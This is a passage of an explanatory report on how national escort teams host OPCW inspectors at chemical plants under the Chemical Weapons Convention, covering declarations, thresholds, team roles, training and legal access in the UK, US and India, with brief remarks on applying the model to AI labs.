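# Hosting international inspectors: national escort teams under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the same task at data centers and AI labs

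## Who takes part in a chemical plant inspection and what it checks

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty in force since 29 April 1997, bans its 193 member states from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers the treaty, and its staff, the Technical Secretariat, carry out inspections. Many chemicals that can go into a weapon also go into plastics, inks and medicines, so the treaty opens ordinary chemical plants to inspection. Officials of the inspected state meet the inspectors at the airport, take them to the plant and stay with them until they leave the country. No treaty provides for similar inspections of data centers or AI laboratories, but a state that agreed to them would need officials to do much the same job.

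Most OPCW inspections now take place at chemical plants. The United States, the last state with a declared stockpile of chemical weapons, finished destroying it in July 2023. In 2024, the OPCW carried out 229 inspections, 200 of them under Article VI, which covers chemical activity for permitted purposes (OPCW, 2025). Most sites inspected under Article VI belong to companies, though a few are government laboratories.

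The main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains the prohibitions and the duty to declare, and a separate annex lists the chemicals. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, usually called the Verification Annex, contains the binding rules for inspections. Its Part II holds the general rules, and later parts hold special rules for each type of site, which prevail where the two differ. National law binds the companies, through the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 in the United Kingdom and an act of 2000 in India.

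### Schedules, declarations and thresholds

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, roughly by their value for warfare and their use in commerce. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent VX. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that ink and dye makers also use. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry uses in large quantities and that have served as weapons or as ingredients for them. For example, armies used phosgene in the First World War, and plastics manufacturers depend on it today.

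A fourth category covers plants that make none of these. An "other chemical production facility" (OCPF) makes discrete organic chemicals, meaning almost any identifiable compound of carbon except its oxides, its sulfides and metal carbonates. One example is a plant that produces acetic acid, which is not itself a concern. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for firms that expect inspectors, explains that such plants matter because their versatile equipment could also make toxic chemicals.

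Inspectors start from states' declarations. Each company reports its activities to the national authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW, and the authority sends the collected figures to The Hague. States report the past year's activity within 90 days of the year's end. They also report planned activity with scheduled chemicals, at least 90 days before the new year for Schedule 1 and at least 60 days before it for Schedules 2 and 3. The figures for Schedule 2 cover production, processing, consumption, imports and exports, while those for Schedule 3 cover only production and trade. The British authority deals with about 350 organizations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

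These declarations are often late or inconsistent. Of the 102 states that reported on past activities in 2024, 76 met the deadline. Exporting and importing states both declare the scheduled chemicals that pass between them, so the OPCW can compare their figures. It found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 such transfers above the declaration threshold. That is a high error rate for data the system depends on, although intent is hard to infer from it.

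Some declared sites are not open to routine inspection. The table lists the thresholds that the British and Indian authorities publish, alongside the OPCW's figures for 2024.

| Type of site | Example chemical | Threshold for inspection | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | VX | Any declared production facility | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 229 | 42 |
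| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | More than 200 tonnes a year | 374 | 10 |
| OCPF | Acetic acid | More than 200 tonnes a year | 4,441 | 137 |

The three Schedule 2 thresholds are lower for more dangerous chemicals. They are ten kilograms for BZ, an incapacitating agent; one tonne for the other toxic chemicals on the list; and ten tonnes for ingredients such as thiodiglycol. A plant exceeds the threshold if it produced, processed or consumed more than that amount in any of the three previous calendar years, or expects to in the next. A factory that only buys and consumes thiodiglycol can therefore receive inspectors. For Schedule 3, only production counts, in the previous year or the coming one. For OCPFs, only production in the previous year counts.

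A plant must declare an organic chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine at 30 tonnes. Inspection starts at 200 tonnes, according to both the British guide and the *Verification* page of India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero causes confusion by giving 30 tonnes in its glossary as the level at which verification begins.

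### What the inspectors have to establish

Every inspection team carries a mandate, the Director-General's written instructions for that visit, and must keep strictly to it under paragraph 39 of Part II. According to the UK government, mandates generally have three aims: to check that the site's declaration is consistent with the facts, that no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals are present or in production, and that nobody is diverting scheduled chemicals to prohibited purposes.

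Inspectors check the declaration at every site. At Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and OCPF sites, they also look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and especially for signs that someone is making them. A Schedule 1 facility makes these chemicals lawfully, so inspectors confirm that it makes only the chemicals it declared, in the declared amounts. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. At Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites, inspectors also check that chemicals have not been diverted. The parts of the Verification Annex on Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs do not include this aim.

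British guidance, by contrast, gives the three aims without dividing them by site, and elsewhere treats the non-diversion of Schedule 3 chemicals as something inspectors need to confirm. It also tells Schedule 3 companies to expect a material balance, an account that compares the amount of a chemical that entered or was made at a site with the amount that left, was used or remains. An escort at a Schedule 3 plant should therefore use the mandate to establish, before the visit starts, how far the inspectors may follow a chemical once the plant has made it.

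Inspectors mostly find errors in paperwork. According to the OPCW, they recorded no "uncertainties" in the 200 inspections of 2024. This is the most serious category, which they use when they cannot confirm a required point. Eleven inspections left an issue that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Three more teams arrived at plants that were below the threshold or otherwise exempt, because the declarations were wrong. These results are good evidence about the sites visited, but they don't measure how many violations the prospect of a visit deters. Deterrence is the other purpose that the British government gives for the system.

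### The four parties and the escort's legal position

Four parties take part in a routine visit:

- **The OPCW team.** Its members are full-time, technically trained staff and nationals of member states. In the UK a team usually has two to four inspectors, and up to six if it will take samples.
- **The escort team.** These are the officials who accompany the inspectors for the inspected state. The UK usually sends two civil servants and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down.
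- **The company.** Its staff explain the plant, open the doors and produce the records. In India refusal, delay or obstruction is an offence.
- **The national authority.** It submits the declarations, receives the OPCW's notice of the visit and answers to the OPCW afterwards. In the UK and India it also supplies the escorts, so a plant manager may see these two parties as one.

The Convention calls the escorts the "in-country escort". Paragraph 9 of Part I of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines them as individuals whom the inspected state specifies, if it wishes, "to accompany and assist the inspection team" from its arrival in the country to its departure. Under paragraph 41 of Part II, the state's representatives accompany the inspectors if the state asks, but the inspectors "must not thereby be delayed or otherwise hindered". Under paragraph 49 of the same part, the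 state's representatives may observe all the team's verification activities.

Escorting is thus a right of the inspected state, and the inspectors cannot insist on it. A state could in theory leave a team to work alone with the company. Under paragraph 35, it would still have to ensure the team's safe conduct to the site, "through an in-country escort or by other means", but it could not observe for itself what the inspectors saw and heard. The inspectors would lose their channel for requesting clarification, because those requests must go through the state's representative.

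The escorts' right to observe is broad, but in practice it is limited by how many escorts the state sends. A British site visit may begin with one group of inspectors and continue with two if the plant is large. Paragraph 49 entitles the escorts to watch both groups. If the state has sent too few escorts to do so, it cannot make the second group wait, because that would be the kind of delay that paragraph 41 forbids.

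### Showing compliance and protecting the company

The UK government's four objectives for its escorts are to meet all the inspectors' legitimate requirements promptly, minimize disruption at the plant, protect confidential company information, and make sure the inspectors stay within the bounds of the Convention. Escorts therefore have to help the state show that it complies, which favors openness, while protecting the company, which often favors limiting access.

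The escorts' duties to help the inspectors and to protect the firm's secrets are usually compatible. A well-prepared plant with complete records gives the inspectors what they need quickly, and a short visit exposes fewer secrets than a long one. The duties conflict when the inspectors want to see something sensitive that may not be relevant. For example, a firm may want to keep inspectors out of a locked workshop where it is building a new process unrelated to its declared chemicals. But inspectors who have to establish that no Schedule 1 production is going on cannot do so from outside the room, and if they get too little access, they may record an uncertainty. An escort who opens the door without preparation may give away a trade secret.

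Sites usually protect unrelated secrets through managed access, which means arrangements such as covering equipment or letting in fewer people, while still allowing inspectors to establish what they need. The British government advises companies to use it sparingly, because routine use arouses suspicion and leads to more requests for information, and reminds them that they must still demonstrate compliance. The government has a strong interest in clean reports, however, and a company might weigh the same risk differently.

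The company is harmed if a secret gets out, but if the inspectors leave with an unresolved question, the state has to explain itself to the OPCW, and other member states may conclude that it is in breach. British law puts some of the second risk on the company, which can be prosecuted if it kept inadequate records or did not allow sufficient access. The escort who advises a firm on confidentiality works for the same department that monitors the firm's compliance with the act, which is relevant when the firm decides what to tell the escorts before an inspection.

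A milder version of the problem arises when inspectors ask for something beyond their mandate. The escort may object, and should, because inspectors are not allowed to go beyond their instructions. But the inspectors' final report also has to describe how the state cooperated, and the Director-General must approach the state if that cooperation falls short. Escorts therefore need to know the mandate well enough to object only when a request exceeds it.

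### Routine and challenge inspections

The inspections described so far are routine ones, in which the OPCW selects a declared site and checks it against its declaration. A challenge inspection takes place when one member state doubts that another is complying and asks the OPCW to inspect a particular place, which can be anywhere under the other state's control, declared or not. The inspected state gets only 12 hours' notice, and a larger team may work around the clock for up to 84 hours. No state had ever requested a challenge inspection when the UK government issued its guide, and the OPCW recorded no request in 2024. Escorts' knowledge of these inspections therefore comes from practice exercises that the UK and some other states have held with the OPCW.

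### How many inspections take place

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections each year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, then rose to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 inspections in 2025, across 39 states: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 at OCPFs. The OPCW plans 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, but the Director-General warned that poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several states might prevent it from reaching the 2026 figure.

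The effort per inspection varies by type of site. In 2024 a Schedule 1 inspection took about 21 inspector-days on average and a Schedule 2 inspection 18, compared with 8 for an OCPF. The chance of a visit varies even more. At the 2024 rate, the OPCW would need about two and a half years to inspect all the Schedule 1 facilities, between five and six for the Schedule 2 sites, and more than thirty for the OCPFs. But the OPCW selects sites with algorithms that take account of perceived risk and earlier inspections, so inspectors will visit some plants several times and others never.

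The number of inspections also varies widely between countries. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention counts 383 industry inspections from 1997 to 18 June 2024, including 217 at OCPFs. India had no more than six a year until 2005. The annual number peaked at 27 in 2013 and was 22 in both 2022 and 2023. The 2023 figure was about one in nine of the OPCW's industry inspections that year.

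The British guide gives an average of ten inspections a year, which is somewhat high. Yearly figures from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero add up to 227 inspections from 1997 to 2025, or just under eight a year. Excluding visits to old chemical weapons and former weapons plants, the average is about six. The UK had ten inspections in 2024 and five in 2025, three of them at industrial sites. A British escort may therefore go months between inspections, and many of the plant managers they meet will never have hosted one.

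## Building and training an escort team

A national authority needs a trained escort team before the OPCW announces a visit. Notice for a Schedule 2 site can be as short as 48 hours, which is enough time to brief experienced people and book their travel but not to train new ones. The authority should already have officials with the legal power to accompany inspectors, a technical expert on call and a named contact at every site open to inspection. It also needs arrangements with customs, immigration and the police, and a file on each site with its past declarations and the results of earlier inspections.

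### How three countries organize their teams

A British escort team usually consists of two officials and a technical adviser from Porton Down. When a plant manager and an inspector disagree about what a piece of equipment could make, the officials can ask their own adviser.

The United States separates the diplomatic work from the escorting. The State Department is the national authority and receives the OPCW's notice. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leads the escorts, whom it calls the host team, at all sites except those that the Departments of War and Energy own or lease. According to BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, the host team's leader determines whether a request for access is reasonable and within the scope of the inspection. This relies heavily on one person's judgment, but the company and the inspectors both know whom to ask.

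The Convention lets a state decide whether to send escorts, but section 19(4) of India's act of 2000 requires an enforcement officer to accompany the inspectors, observe all their verification activities and clear up ambiguities. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, the Indian National Authority's training manual for escort officers, identifies this officer as the Convention's in-country escort. According to the manual's checklist, the authority should expect the inspectors to split into two groups, one touring the plant and the other reviewing records. One officer cannot observe both groups, so an Indian team needs at least two officers.

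India appoints a Chief Escort Officer and the other escorts after the notice arrives. The UK also assembles its team for each inspection. Everyone the authority might appoint therefore needs training, including people who may not serve for a year or more.

### Roles and skills

The three governments' guidance describes tasks more often than posts. The tasks fall into five roles, which a small team has to share.

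| Role | Main tasks | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Receives the mandate, responds to requests for access, signs the preliminary findings | Close knowledge of the mandate and the Verification Annex, and the authority to decide on the spot |
| Technical adviser | Checks the inspectors' equipment, explains the chemistry, judges what a request would reveal | Process chemistry, and knowledge of how a plant could make chemical weapons |
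| Records officer | Helps the company trace its declared figures back to production logs and invoices | Familiarity with declaration forms, stock accounts and company databases |
| Logistics officer | Arranges border clearance, transport, interpreters, working rooms and meals | Good contacts at the airport and with local officials |
| Company liaison | Prepares plant staff, collects the firm's list of secrets, passes questions to the right person | Knowledge of the site and its safety rules, and the company's trust |

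The technical adviser has to keep up with specialist inspectors. In the Indian manual's sample mandate for inspecting a fictional OCPF, the inspection team consists of a team leader, an analytical chemist, a chemical production technologist and a chemical production logistician. The manual does not provide for a separate technical adviser on the escort team, so unless the authority chooses escort officers with a background in chemistry, the team will depend on the company to explain its own plant. Of the roles on an escort team, the technical adviser's would change most at an AI laboratory.

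The logistics officer has to deal with many people outside the escort team. In India, the National Authority informs customs, airport security and the civil aviation authorities. It also informs the District Magistrate and the industries department of the state where the plant is, and asks for local liaison officers. The escort team is the contact point for all of them. The sample notice in the manual asks for two technically qualified interpreters and mentions that one inspector is a vegetarian. Interpreters who know chemical terms are hard to find at two days' notice, so an authority should keep a list of them.

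If the inspectors split into two groups, a British team of three can cover both. The technical adviser would normally go with the group in the plant, and an official who knows the declaration would stay with the group reviewing records. The leader can then move between them. Small teams have trouble when only the leader understands the records, because a dispute over access to a building then stops the records review too.

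### What the Indian manual teaches

In its manual, India's National Authority gives escort officers five functions: keeping the inspection running smoothly, arranging the logistics, keeping the inspection within the mandate and the Convention, protecting the plant's confidential information, and clearing up doubts. The manual explains the aims, notice periods, time limits and areas open to inspection for each type of industrial site. It also includes a sample notice, a sample mandate, a checklist covering the period from the notice to the inspectors' departure, and two OPCW guides, one of them on how to receive an inspection. The authority calls the manual an introduction and expects officers to study the Convention, the act and the OPCW's handbook on declarations separately.

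Parts of the manual are out of date. It counts 180 member states instead of 193 and treats April 2007 as the deadline for destroying chemical weapons.

A summary table in the manual contains a more serious mistake. It gives "not more than 48 hours" for both the notice and the length of a Schedule 2 inspection, while the main text correctly gives at least 48 hours' notice and up to 96 hours for the inspection. An escort who relied on the table might tell a plant manager to keep staff available for two days when the inspectors could stay for four. The table also lists non-diversion as an aim of inspections at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, but the main text and the sample mandate do not. As a result, an escort might let inspectors trace a chemical further than their instructions allow. Training material should therefore refer officers to the Verification Annex for every time limit and aim, and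 someone should check the material against the annex whenever the authority reissues the material.

The manual also explains rules much better than it explains how to handle disagreements. Officers learn that the inspectors' requests may conflict with the company's confidentiality policy, and that they should then "establish a formal process for removal of ambiguities". The manual does not describe that process, including who speaks first, how long the company has to propose an alternative, and when the leader should telephone the capital. An officer can know every paragraph of the Convention and still not know what to do when a plant manager refuses to open a locked door for an inspector.

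An authority could fill this gap with a one-page procedure. For example, the escort could ask the inspector which aim of the mandate the request serves, speak privately with the company, offer another way to establish the same fact, and record the request and the answer. Escorts can practice these steps in an office, with colleagues playing the inspector and the manager.

### Preparing companies

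The three countries also prepare companies at different times. The UK government visits every newly declared Schedule 2 site that exceeds the declaration threshold, which is lower than the inspection threshold. It visits Schedule 3 sites only once they exceed the inspection threshold of 200 tonnes. Officials talk managers through the declaration, the inspection procedure and their legal obligations. OCPFs can usually get such a visit on request once notice of an inspection has arrived.

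In the United States, BIS offers help when it notifies a company of an inspection and asks whether the company consents. If the company accepts the offer, the host team arrives before the inspectors and helps staff prepare their opening briefing, get the plant ready for the tour, put the records in order and review or draft the inspection plan. India sends an advance team to the site one or two days before every inspection to learn about the plant and its confidentiality rules. When the OPCW gives only 48 hours' notice, that team may have to leave on the day the notice arrives.

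Early visits are better for correcting records. Inspectors at a Schedule 2 site check declarations for the three previous years, and no advance team can reconstruct three years of missing stock records in two days. But British Schedule 2 sites receive an inspection every three to four years on average, so managers who met the officials on an early visit may have left or forgotten what they learned by the time the inspectors come. A late visit reaches the people who will host the inspection. If the authority has enough staff, the best arrangement is probably an early visit to check the records and a short one just before the inspection to rehearse the briefing.

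The British arrangement gives OCPFs the least preparation, although they receive most of the OPCW's industry inspections. This is defensible because their inspections are shorter and involve fewer records. But it has a drawback, since the UK government reports that small errors in declarations are common at these sites, particularly on first inspections. A yearly telephone call to check the plant's address, owner and product codes would prevent some of these errors.

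Before any visit by inspectors, the company should:

- appoint a liaison officer and a deputy;
- check its declaration against the original records;
- prepare the opening briefing;
- list the information it wants to protect, and explain why each item is unrelated to the inspection;
- make sure that people who know each plant and each set of records will be available.

The list of secrets is particularly important in the United States because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes the company responsible for identifying confidential business information. The host team treats information as confidential only if the company has identified it. Companies also have to explain the boundaries of the declared site to the host team before the inspectors arrive. If the declared site is smaller than the area inside the fence, BIS suggests giving it its own name so that inspectors don't expect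 to see the whole complex.

### What trial inspections showed

Governments began rehearsing inspections years before the Convention existed. In June 1986, Australia submitted a paper on a trial inspection in its chemical industry, according to the CBW Events catalogue. Other states followed while negotiating the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. West Germany held a trial on 9 February 1989 at a plant that could switch between products and was making a chemical on the draft Schedule 2, according to a report reproduced by the Conference on Disarmament (1989).

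Some trials simulated challenge inspections at civilian and military sites. The German Democratic Republic's *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990) and the Czech and Slovak Federal Republic's *Report on a trial challenge inspection at a military facility* (1990) each describe one.

In August 1991, Australia ran a trial inspection designed for the kind of site that now receives most inspections. The plant represented either a Schedule 3 site or what the negotiators then called an "other relevant" facility (Conference on Disarmament, 1992, CD/1128). The trial was part of a five-day workshop for government chemists, and participants from 16 countries in Asia and the Pacific observed it. Australia wanted an inspection that would preferably fit into one working day and would not need a facility agreement, the site-by-site agreement on procedures that a state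 negotiates with the OPCW. Company staff first briefed the inspectors, who then had to judge whether the activities they saw matched the briefing, look for unusual features that might suggest a violation, and check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. If they found any, they had to consider whether the amount was consistent with legitimate use below the reporting threshold.

The Convention's rules for Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs resemble this design. Inspections last up to 24 hours, and the state does not need a facility agreement. The inspectors therefore have no agreed description of the site to work from, which makes the company's opening briefing especially important.

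Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, found that several national reports on the trials described a cooperative atmosphere as fundamental to solving confidentiality problems quickly. The UK held four trials at military sites, where inspectors chose a random selection of places to examine. It concluded that inspectors could work effectively even at sites that store nuclear weapons. Because escorts cannot predict which places inspectors will choose, they must know beforehand what is in every building.

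These findings should be treated with some caution because they come from governments that were testing their own proposals. In a national trial, the government that wants to protect the secrets also organizes the inspection. Cooperation is easier when nobody involved works for a foreign competitor or suspects the host of cheating. Australia's aims did not include hiding a violation for the inspectors to find. Its trial could therefore show whether a one-day inspection was workable, but not how often such an inspection would catch a violator.

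Exercises with the OPCW, such as the practice challenge inspections the UK has held, remove one of these weaknesses because real inspectors take part. They can test whether escorts reach the site in time, keep up with a larger team and work through the night. They can't reproduce the political pressure of a real accusation, or show how a company would behave if it had something to hide.

A mock inspection for new escorts can be much simpler. Two officials who know the procedure can play the inspectors at a volunteer plant, using a realistic notice and mandate. They should surprise the escorts with problems, such as a request to see a building outside the plan, an invoice the company cannot find, or a decision to split into two groups. The exercise should continue until the escorts have reviewed and signed a preliminary report, because errors they miss then are harder to correct later.

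### Keeping experience in the team

Even a well-trained team loses its skills if people move on quickly and inspections are as rare as they are in the UK. If one of the two British officials who usually serve changes jobs, half the administrative experience leaves too. The UK government attributes its mostly trouble-free inspections largely to the experience of its national authority and to good preparation by companies. If that assessment is right, losing experienced staff could make inspections go less smoothly. India receives more inspections, which provide more practice overall, but individual officers benefit only if the authority appoints the same people repeatedly.

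Good files make up for some of this. Indian escorts study a site's previous declarations, its inspection history and any facility agreement before they travel. BIS publishes a collection of lessons from industrial inspections for companies. An authority can add a short note after each visit on what the inspectors asked for, what caused delay and how the escorts resolved it. New escorts should attend at least one inspection as an extra team member before they take responsibility for a group of inspectors. If no inspection is coming up, the authority can send them on a preliminary visit to a company, where they can ask basic questions without taking up the inspectors' time.

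## From the inspection notice to arrival at the plant

For the host state, an inspection begins when the Director-General's notice reaches the national authority. The state has one hour to acknowledge it. In the United States, officials should then give the company written notice within six hours, and the company has four hours to say whether it consents. Once the inspectors land, the state must be ready to get them to the plant within 12 hours. The escorts have to prepare within these limits.

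### How much notice each type of site gets

The minimum notice depends on the type of site. Some notice periods end when the inspectors reach the point of entry (an airport or other place the state has designated for their arrival), while others end when they reach the plant, as the US rules in BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* show.

| Type of inspection | Minimum notice | Measured to arrival at |
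|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, initial | 72 hours | Point of entry |
| Schedule 1, routine | 24 hours | Point of entry |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | Plant site |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | Plant site |
| OCPF | 120 hours | Plant site |
| Challenge | 12 hours | Point of entry |

The notice period for a Schedule 1 facility ends when the inspectors reach the airport, while for other sites it also includes their journey to the site. If a plant is ten hours from the airport, it gets at least 34 hours' warning of a routine inspection as a Schedule 1 facility. As a Schedule 2 site it gets at least 48 hours, but the escorts may have to be at the airport 38 hours after the notice. A fact sheet in the training manual of India's National Authority gives every period as time "before inspection", which could lead an escort to arrive at the airport late.

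The OPCW may give more notice than the minimum. The UK government tells companies that the length of notice also depends on whether the inspectors plan to take samples, but it gives no separate figure for inspections with sampling.

### The notice and the first hour

Under paragraph 32 of Part II of the Verification Annex, the notice must give:

- the type of inspection;
- the point of entry;
- the date and estimated time of arrival there;
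- the means of arrival;
- the site;
- the names of the inspectors and their assistants;
- the clearance for any special flight.

The sample notice in the Indian manual adds details the logistics officer will need, including the inspectors' passport numbers and their flight number. It also estimates their equipment at about one cubic meter and 150 kilograms, so an ordinary car would not be enough. The sample is less useful as a guide to timing, because its reference number appears to contain the date 29 April 2003, about five weeks before the arrival on 4 June. An authority that uses the form in exercises should shorten the interval to five days or less.

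The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the notice to be acknowledged within one hour, even at night or on a weekend, so the authority needs a duty officer who can read it, reply and start calling people at any hour. If one state's plant is on another state's territory, both states receive the notice at the same time.

Visas should not take up any of this time, because each state has to issue inspectors with multiple-entry visas, valid for at least two years, within 30 days of acknowledging the list that names them. An authority that lets these visas lapse may have to ask the immigration service for a new one overnight.

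The duty officer next has to match the site's name or code to the declarations and tell the company. British officials telephone the company's representative as soon as the notice arrives, then confirm in writing when the inspectors will come, who the inspectors and escorts are, what the inspection will focus on and what the site has to provide. Telephoning first is better because it gives a Schedule 2 plant almost the full 48 hours to prepare, while a US plant gets 42 if officials take the full six hours to notify it.

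### Getting legal access to the plant

The Convention obliges the state to admit the inspectors, but the state also needs power under its own law to let them into a company's plant. The United States asks the company first and goes to a judge if the company refuses. In the UK, a minister's authorization is enough.

The US rules come from the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The State Department must give the owner and the operator written notice within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, "or as soon as possible thereafter". The notice gives the reason the OPCW selected the site, the type and timing of the inspection, and the inspectors' names. If officials cannot reach anyone, they may post the notice prominently at the plant. BIS separately asks for consent from the person named in the company's declaration. If a BIS advance team is available, its help is free. The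 rules still specify a fax for both messages, so companies should check that the number they gave reaches a fax machine somebody monitors.

A company may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason", according to the text of the act on govinfo, and a facility agreement does not remove this right. If the company does not consent within four hours of receiving BIS's message, BIS seeks an administrative warrant. The government does not have to show that it suspects a violation, but its sworn statement must show, among other things, that the site is subject to routine inspection, that the OPCW selected it by the Convention's procedures, and that the visit would not exceed the limits on inspections. These include a national limit of 20 a year for Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs combined. The judge must then issue the warrant promptly, and normally hears only the government.

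Refusal therefore gains a company very little. A company that consents agrees to the same degree of access that the act provides, and it can spend the time preparing its records instead of talking to lawyers. A warrant might reassure a company worried about the scope of the visit, because it sets out the areas and documents that the inspectors may search. A company that wilfully blocks an inspection the act authorizes faces administrative and criminal proceedings under BIS rules.

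Some managers may hesitate because they fear that officials will use the visit to look for other offenses. The act partly addresses this fear by barring employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from accompanying the inspectors. It also requires an FBI special agent to accompany every inspection except those at chemical weapons destruction facilities. The host team should explain both rules when it asks for consent.

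Challenge inspections are harder to authorize. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The act also lets the president deny a request to inspect any US facility if the inspection may threaten national security. But the British authorities tell companies that, under the Convention, member states cannot refuse an OPCW inspection. A president who used this power would therefore probably put the United States in breach of the treaty, even though US law allows the refusal.

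British law allows an inspection without the company's consent or a judge's approval. The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* lets the Secretary of State issue an authorization that specifies the area, the type of inspection, the inspectors, and the head of the escort team. The authorization gives the inspectors the Convention's rights of access within that area. Police officers may help if the escorts ask, and may use reasonable force. The occupier can ask an escort to show a copy of the authorization, but nobody can challenge it in court until the inspection is over. Before leaving for the airport, escorts should check that the authorization covers the whole plant site, because inspectors may ask to see buildings outside the declared plants. If it doesn't, the Secretary of State can amend it.

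It is an offense to wilfully obstruct the inspectors or to refuse, without reasonable excuse, a request from an escort or police officer to help the inspection. The penalty is a fine, with a statutory maximum in the lower courts and no stated ceiling in the higher ones. Section 26 of the act creates this offense, although the government's guide for companies attributes it to section 25, which deals with authorizations. Failing without reasonable excuse to keep records that the minister has required by written notice is a separate offense.

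Ireland's *Chemical Weapons Act, 1997* lets authorized officers enter declared sites at any reasonable time to check compliance, and they need a warrant only if they want to use force.

The British system is easier for escorts to plan around because the minister can sign before the inspectors' plane takes off. American escorts may have to meet inspectors at the airport without knowing whether the plant will let them in. But the US system lets an independent judge check that the OPCW and the government have followed the rules, although the company is unlikely to get a hearing beforehand in either country.

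### Arrival and the journey to the plant

Each state designates its points of entry within 30 days after the Convention takes effect for it. Inspectors must be able to reach every site within 12 hours from at least one of these points. Changes to the list take effect only after 30 days, so a state cannot divert a team by changing the list after a notice arrives. The UK has designated six airports, from Southampton to Edinburgh, and inspectors usually land at the one closest to the plant. India uses only Delhi. Using a single airport makes it easier to keep customs and immigration staff familiar with the procedure, but inspectors bound for a plant in the far south need another flight and perhaps a long drive, all within the 12 hours.

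At the airport, the head of the inspection team hands over the mandate. The leader of a British escort team opens it and checks its accuracy and the Director-General's signature. Escorts and border officials compare the inspectors' United Nations passports with the notice and the mandate, and the technical adviser checks the equipment. The escorts then raise anything the plant has told them about safety rules, staff availability or records, and telephone the plant with an arrival time. The OPCW guide in the Indian manual recommends finding a suitable room for all this and arranging for the inspectors to go through customs and immigration ahead of other passengers.

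Everyone who deals with the inspectors needs to know about their immunities. From arrival to departure, they have many of the protections of diplomats:

- Officials may not arrest or detain them.
- Their papers and correspondence are inviolable.
- Their hotel rooms and offices have the same protection as a diplomat's home.
- Their samples and approved equipment are inviolable and exempt from customs duty, subject to the Convention's own rules on checking equipment.

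The inspectors must still respect local laws, and the Director-General can waive their immunity from legal proceedings if that immunity would obstruct justice. If a customs officer starts reading an inspector's notes, the escort should step in at once, because the officer would be breaching the Convention even if the search seemed routine.

Inspectors normally take scheduled flights. For challenge inspections, or when no scheduled flight would arrive in time, the OPCW may use its own or a chartered aircraft. The OPCW files a flight plan at least six hours before the aircraft leaves the last airfield outside the country, and the state must make sure the plan is approved at least three hours before departure. The state provides parking, security and fuel for the aircraft. The OPCW pays for the fuel and security, and reimburses the state for the team's transport, lodging and meals.

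The 12-hour limit covers the airport formalities as well as the journey. The flight in the Indian sample notice lands at 12:45, so the state would have to be able to get the inspectors to the plant by 00:45 the next morning. The inspectors may prefer to sleep and start during normal working hours, but the escorts should have transport ready in case they do not.

### A Schedule 2 inspection hour by hour

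The table shows a hypothetical Schedule 2 inspection in the United States in which the OPCW gives the minimum notice, officials and the company take all the time the rules normally allow, and the plant is 12 hours from the point of entry.

| Hours after the notice | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The State Department receives the OPCW's notice |
| 1 | Deadline for acknowledging it |
| 6 | The company receives written notice and BIS's request for consent |
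| 10 | The company's time to consent ends, and BIS seeks a warrant |
| 24 to 48 | BIS's advance team usually arrives in the area |
| 36 | The inspectors land |
| 48 | The inspectors reach the plant |

BIS knows of a refusal by hour 10, which leaves 38 hours to get a warrant before the inspectors reach the gate. Only 26 of those hours come before they land. This should usually be enough if a judge is available, since the judge has to act promptly and the facts are fairly standard. But if the inspectors are due at the gate at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the notice could arrive at 9 a.m. on Saturday, and BIS might not know of a refusal until 7 p.m. that day. All 38 hours would then fall outside normal court hours. BIS therefore needs a draft of the sworn statement for each type of site, and government lawyers need to know how to reach a judge on a weekend.

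Officials can also gain time by contacting the company sooner. If BIS reaches the company one hour after the notice instead of six, it knows the company's answer by hour 5 and has 43 hours left to get a warrant if the company refuses. The rules allow written notice later than six hours if officials cannot manage it sooner, but any such delay reduces the time for a warrant. A routine Schedule 1 inspection leaves even less time, since the inspectors may land only 14 hours after BIS learns of a refusal. At an OCPF, BIS would have 110 hours before the inspectors reached the plant.

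The advance team may have very little time at a Schedule 2 site. If it arrives a day after the notice, it has 24 hours, including a night, to help the company with its briefing and records. If it takes two days to get there, it arrives at the same time as the inspectors. The team can't also meet the inspectors at a distant airport 36 hours after the notice, so BIS needs enough staff for two groups. A company that wants help should ask for it in its first conversation with BIS.

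If a company has recently bought a plant and the previous owner did not hand over the records, the company must tell BIS when it receives notice of the inspection, and BIS may then contact the previous owner. A weekend search for old production logs at another company is unlikely to succeed, so the new owner should ask for them when it buys the plant.

### What a plant could hide in 48 or 120 hours

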